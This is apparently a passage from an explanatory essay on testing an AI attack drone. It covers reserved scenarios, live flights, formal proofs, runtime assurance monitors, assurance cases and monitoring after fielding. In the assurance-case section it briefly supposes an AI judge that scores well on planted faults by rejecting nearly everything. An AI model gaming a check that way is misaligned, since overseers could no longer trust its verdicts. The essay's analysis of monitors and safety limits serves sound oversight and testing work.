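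Reserved scenarios can reveal that the generated ones were too easy. If the drone fails 1% of 3,000 generated runs and 8 of 100 reserved ones, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. At a true failure rate of 1%, the probability of eight or more failures in 100 runs is less than 1 in 100,000. The people who wrote the reserved scenarios may have chosen harder conditions, so 8% is not an estimate of the failure rate in the field. Engineers can still use the eight failures to decide what to investigate.

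Once developers retrain the drone on a reserved scenario, that scenario becomes training data and can no longer serve as an independent test. A team that has 200 reserved scenarios and reveals 50 after each weekly update will run out in a month. NIST, the US standards institute, is building a platform that grades AI models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). An armed force would need something similar, with people who keep adding new cases. Even then, incident data cover only past fighting and the failures that someone noticed.

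### Predictions before the flight

Testers can check the simulator with a few live flights if they record its predictions first. Otherwise, engineers can adjust the simulated wind or camera until the results match, and that match will be little evidence that the simulator can predict the next flight.

A few live flights reveal little about rare failures, but they reveal a lot about quantities that testers can measure on every flight. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone first detects a dummy in thin smoke at 120 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 15 metres. In ten live flights, the average detection distance is 90 metres. The standard error is 15/√10, or about 4.7 metres, so the prediction is off by more than six standard errors. Even if all ten flights ended safely, they show that the simulator overestimates the drone's detection distance in thin smoke.

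The Department of Defense suggests live-testing the autonomy software on substitute aircraft, ranging from a foam hobby plane to the X-62A, before using the finished weapon. This makes crashes cheaper, but a substitute's camera and handling may differ from the weapon's. CNAS recommends that test-safety rules account for the different risk to life when no crew is on board, which could allow riskier test flights.

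None of this helps if nobody lights a fire on the test range, so testers should take some of the flight conditions from the reserved scenarios.

### Proofs and runtime assurance

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property. One method, model checking, examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. It can cover situations nobody thought to test, but only for properties that someone can define exactly.

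Engineers might prove that the drone never arms its warhead outside a permitted area. The proof holds in smoke and rain, because neither affects the logic. But it assumes that the drone knows its position. If an enemy tampers with the satellite signal so that the drone's calculated position is off by 300 metres, the drone can follow the rule and still strike outside the area. The Department of Defense says that formal verification needs specialists, can take too much computation for large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

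Engineers can prove mathematically that a drone will never attack an object it has labelled a civilian, but they cannot prove that its labels are correct. If the drone labels a shepherd a soldier, it can attack him without contradicting the proof. Proving that the label is right would require a mathematical definition of which images show a civilian, and nobody has one.

Runtime assurance limits what the autonomy can do during the mission. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common design. Complex software controls the vehicle, but engineers cannot fully verify it, so a simple monitor checks for an imminent breach of a safety limit. When the monitor detects one, it switches control to a verified backup. One such system on F-16s prevents crashes into the ground by rolling the wings level and pulling up.

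In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a gentler version, which blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, on the X-62A. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. The system kept the aircraft at its permitted altitudes and out of restricted airspace, but the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded differently from the simplified model behind the guarantee. The system also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which somewhat reduces the pilot's freedom to manoeuvre.

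This is good evidence from a real military jet, although in these flights the system supervised a human pilot, not an AI. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues relaxed the requirement for a verified backup by checking the backup's commands during operation. In simulation, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, even though some of the networks' commands were unsafe.

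Runtime assurance is useful against shared blind spots because its monitor can work in conditions that no tester imagined. But the monitor needs a measurement to act on, such as the altitude from an altimeter, and no instrument measures whether a person is a civilian. To judge that, the monitor would need a second recognition program, which could make the same mistake as the first.

The monitor could use an indirect rule and break off the attack whenever the image has too little contrast for reliable recognition. This would stop many attacks in thick smoke, however confident the drone's own software was. It would also stop some lawful attacks, and it would not protect the armed shepherd on a clear day.

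### Keeping track of the evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for its purpose. It divides a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the drone, one claim might be that it breaks off an attack when civilians appear in smoke. The evidence might be 500 simulated runs and an AI judge's scores.

The case should record which evidence AI produced, with which model and from which documents. An official can then see whether the generator and the judge share a base model, which would make the evidence less varied than it looks. The case should also include the judge's reasons, because a judge could score well on planted faults by rejecting nearly everything. One of Mahmud's models flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

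The Department of Defense lists the drawbacks as time, complexity and the difficulty of judging how much confidence the whole argument deserves. The people writing the case, or a language model writing for them, may also choose the evidence that makes it persuasive. An armed force could reduce that risk by assigning someone to argue that the drone is unfit.

### Monitoring after fielding

No test campaign can cover every condition, so the Department of Defense recommends that testing continue after a system is fielded. That testing should include data logging, user feedback, regular realistic tests and red teams, which try to make the system fail. NPR reported that not every project in GAO's survey had clear plans for testing after fielding.

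An attack drone is hard to monitor because it destroys itself. It has to transmit its recording before impact, and investigators need other evidence, such as later photographs, to establish whom it hit. If a model of drone wrongly kills civilians in 1% of attacks, investigators must examine about 300 attacks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If they can examine only one attack in four, that takes about 1,200 attacks, of which about 12 would have wrongly killed civilians.

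This is a strong argument for limiting a weapon's use at first. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, Davidovic and Regan call for testing throughout a weapon's life and gradual fielding within clearly defined limits. The drone might begin in open country by day, where few civilians are at risk, and move on to villages only after investigators have examined enough attacks.

Engineers can also use each field failure to test the AI evaluation system. They can check whether the generated scenarios included the condition under which the weapon failed, and whether the AI judge flags the recording. Unlike planted faults, these faults occurred naturally and the original testing missed them.

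### A combination for the attack drone

The drone still fails to notice civilians in smoke, and its testers do not know this. They could combine the following checks:

| Check | What it relies on | Would it reveal the failure in smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| AI generator and AI judge | Simulator, requirements document, base models | Only if the simulator has smoke, the generator uses it and the judge recognises the failure |
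| Second AI tester from another supplier | The same simulator and requirements document, perhaps the same base model | On the same conditions |
| Planted faults | The faults that a separate team thought of | It reveals the tester's gap if someone plants a smoke fault |
| Reserved scenarios, flown live and scored by people | Field reports, range equipment, the scorers' idea of a civilian | Yes, if the reports mention smoke and the range can produce it |
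| Runtime monitor for location and image contrast | Navigation, and a sensible contrast limit | No, but it prevents some of the attacks |
| Monitoring after fielding | Transmitted recordings and investigations | Yes, but perhaps after someone has died |

The first two checks, both AI testers, share a simulator. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the simulator cannot reproduce smoke, but if it can, both testers will find the failure. The chance that both miss it is then 50%, the same as for one tester alone. Adding a live test with an independent 50% chance of including smoke cuts the chance that all three miss the failure to 25%. Three fully independent checks would cut it to 12.5%. If the armed force can afford to add only one check to the first AI tester, it should choose the live test over the second AI tester.

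Nearly all the checks can also rely on the same definition of a civilian. Human scorers who use the requirements document would approve the attack on the armed shepherd, as the AI judge did. Someone who has not worked from that document, such as a military lawyer who knows the region, should write the expected results for some of the reserved scenarios.

### When delay costs lives

All this takes time, and soldiers may die while they wait for a better weapon. Civilians may also die if the military uses less accurate artillery in the meantime. If the drone would prevent ten deaths a month, three more months of testing would mean 30 deaths that it could have prevented. The tests would still be worthwhile if they had a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 200 people, since they would save 40 lives on average. Davidovic and Regan accept that AI-enabled weapons might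 reduce civilian casualties, but they warn that fear of a rival's progress can push states to field weapons without enough testing.

Testers can scale the checks to the consequences of failure. The National Academies note that the effort spent on making an AI model trustworthy naturally depends on its intended use, and that a system that makes recommendations can tolerate more errors than one that controls a vehicle. A drone that only photographs empty roads may need little more than AI-generated tests and a sample of human review. An interceptor that attacks missiles over open sea needs live tests against decoys, but few scenarios with civilians. The attack drone needs every check in the table before anyone uses it in a village.

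Gradual fielding also shortens the delay. The drone can enter service in open country while testers are still testing it in smoke and at dusk, as long as crews keep to those limits. Crews will be tempted to exceed them, like the aircrews who found new uses for the GBU-12. The runtime monitor can keep the drone inside the permitted area, but someone outside the unit should control the monitor's settings.
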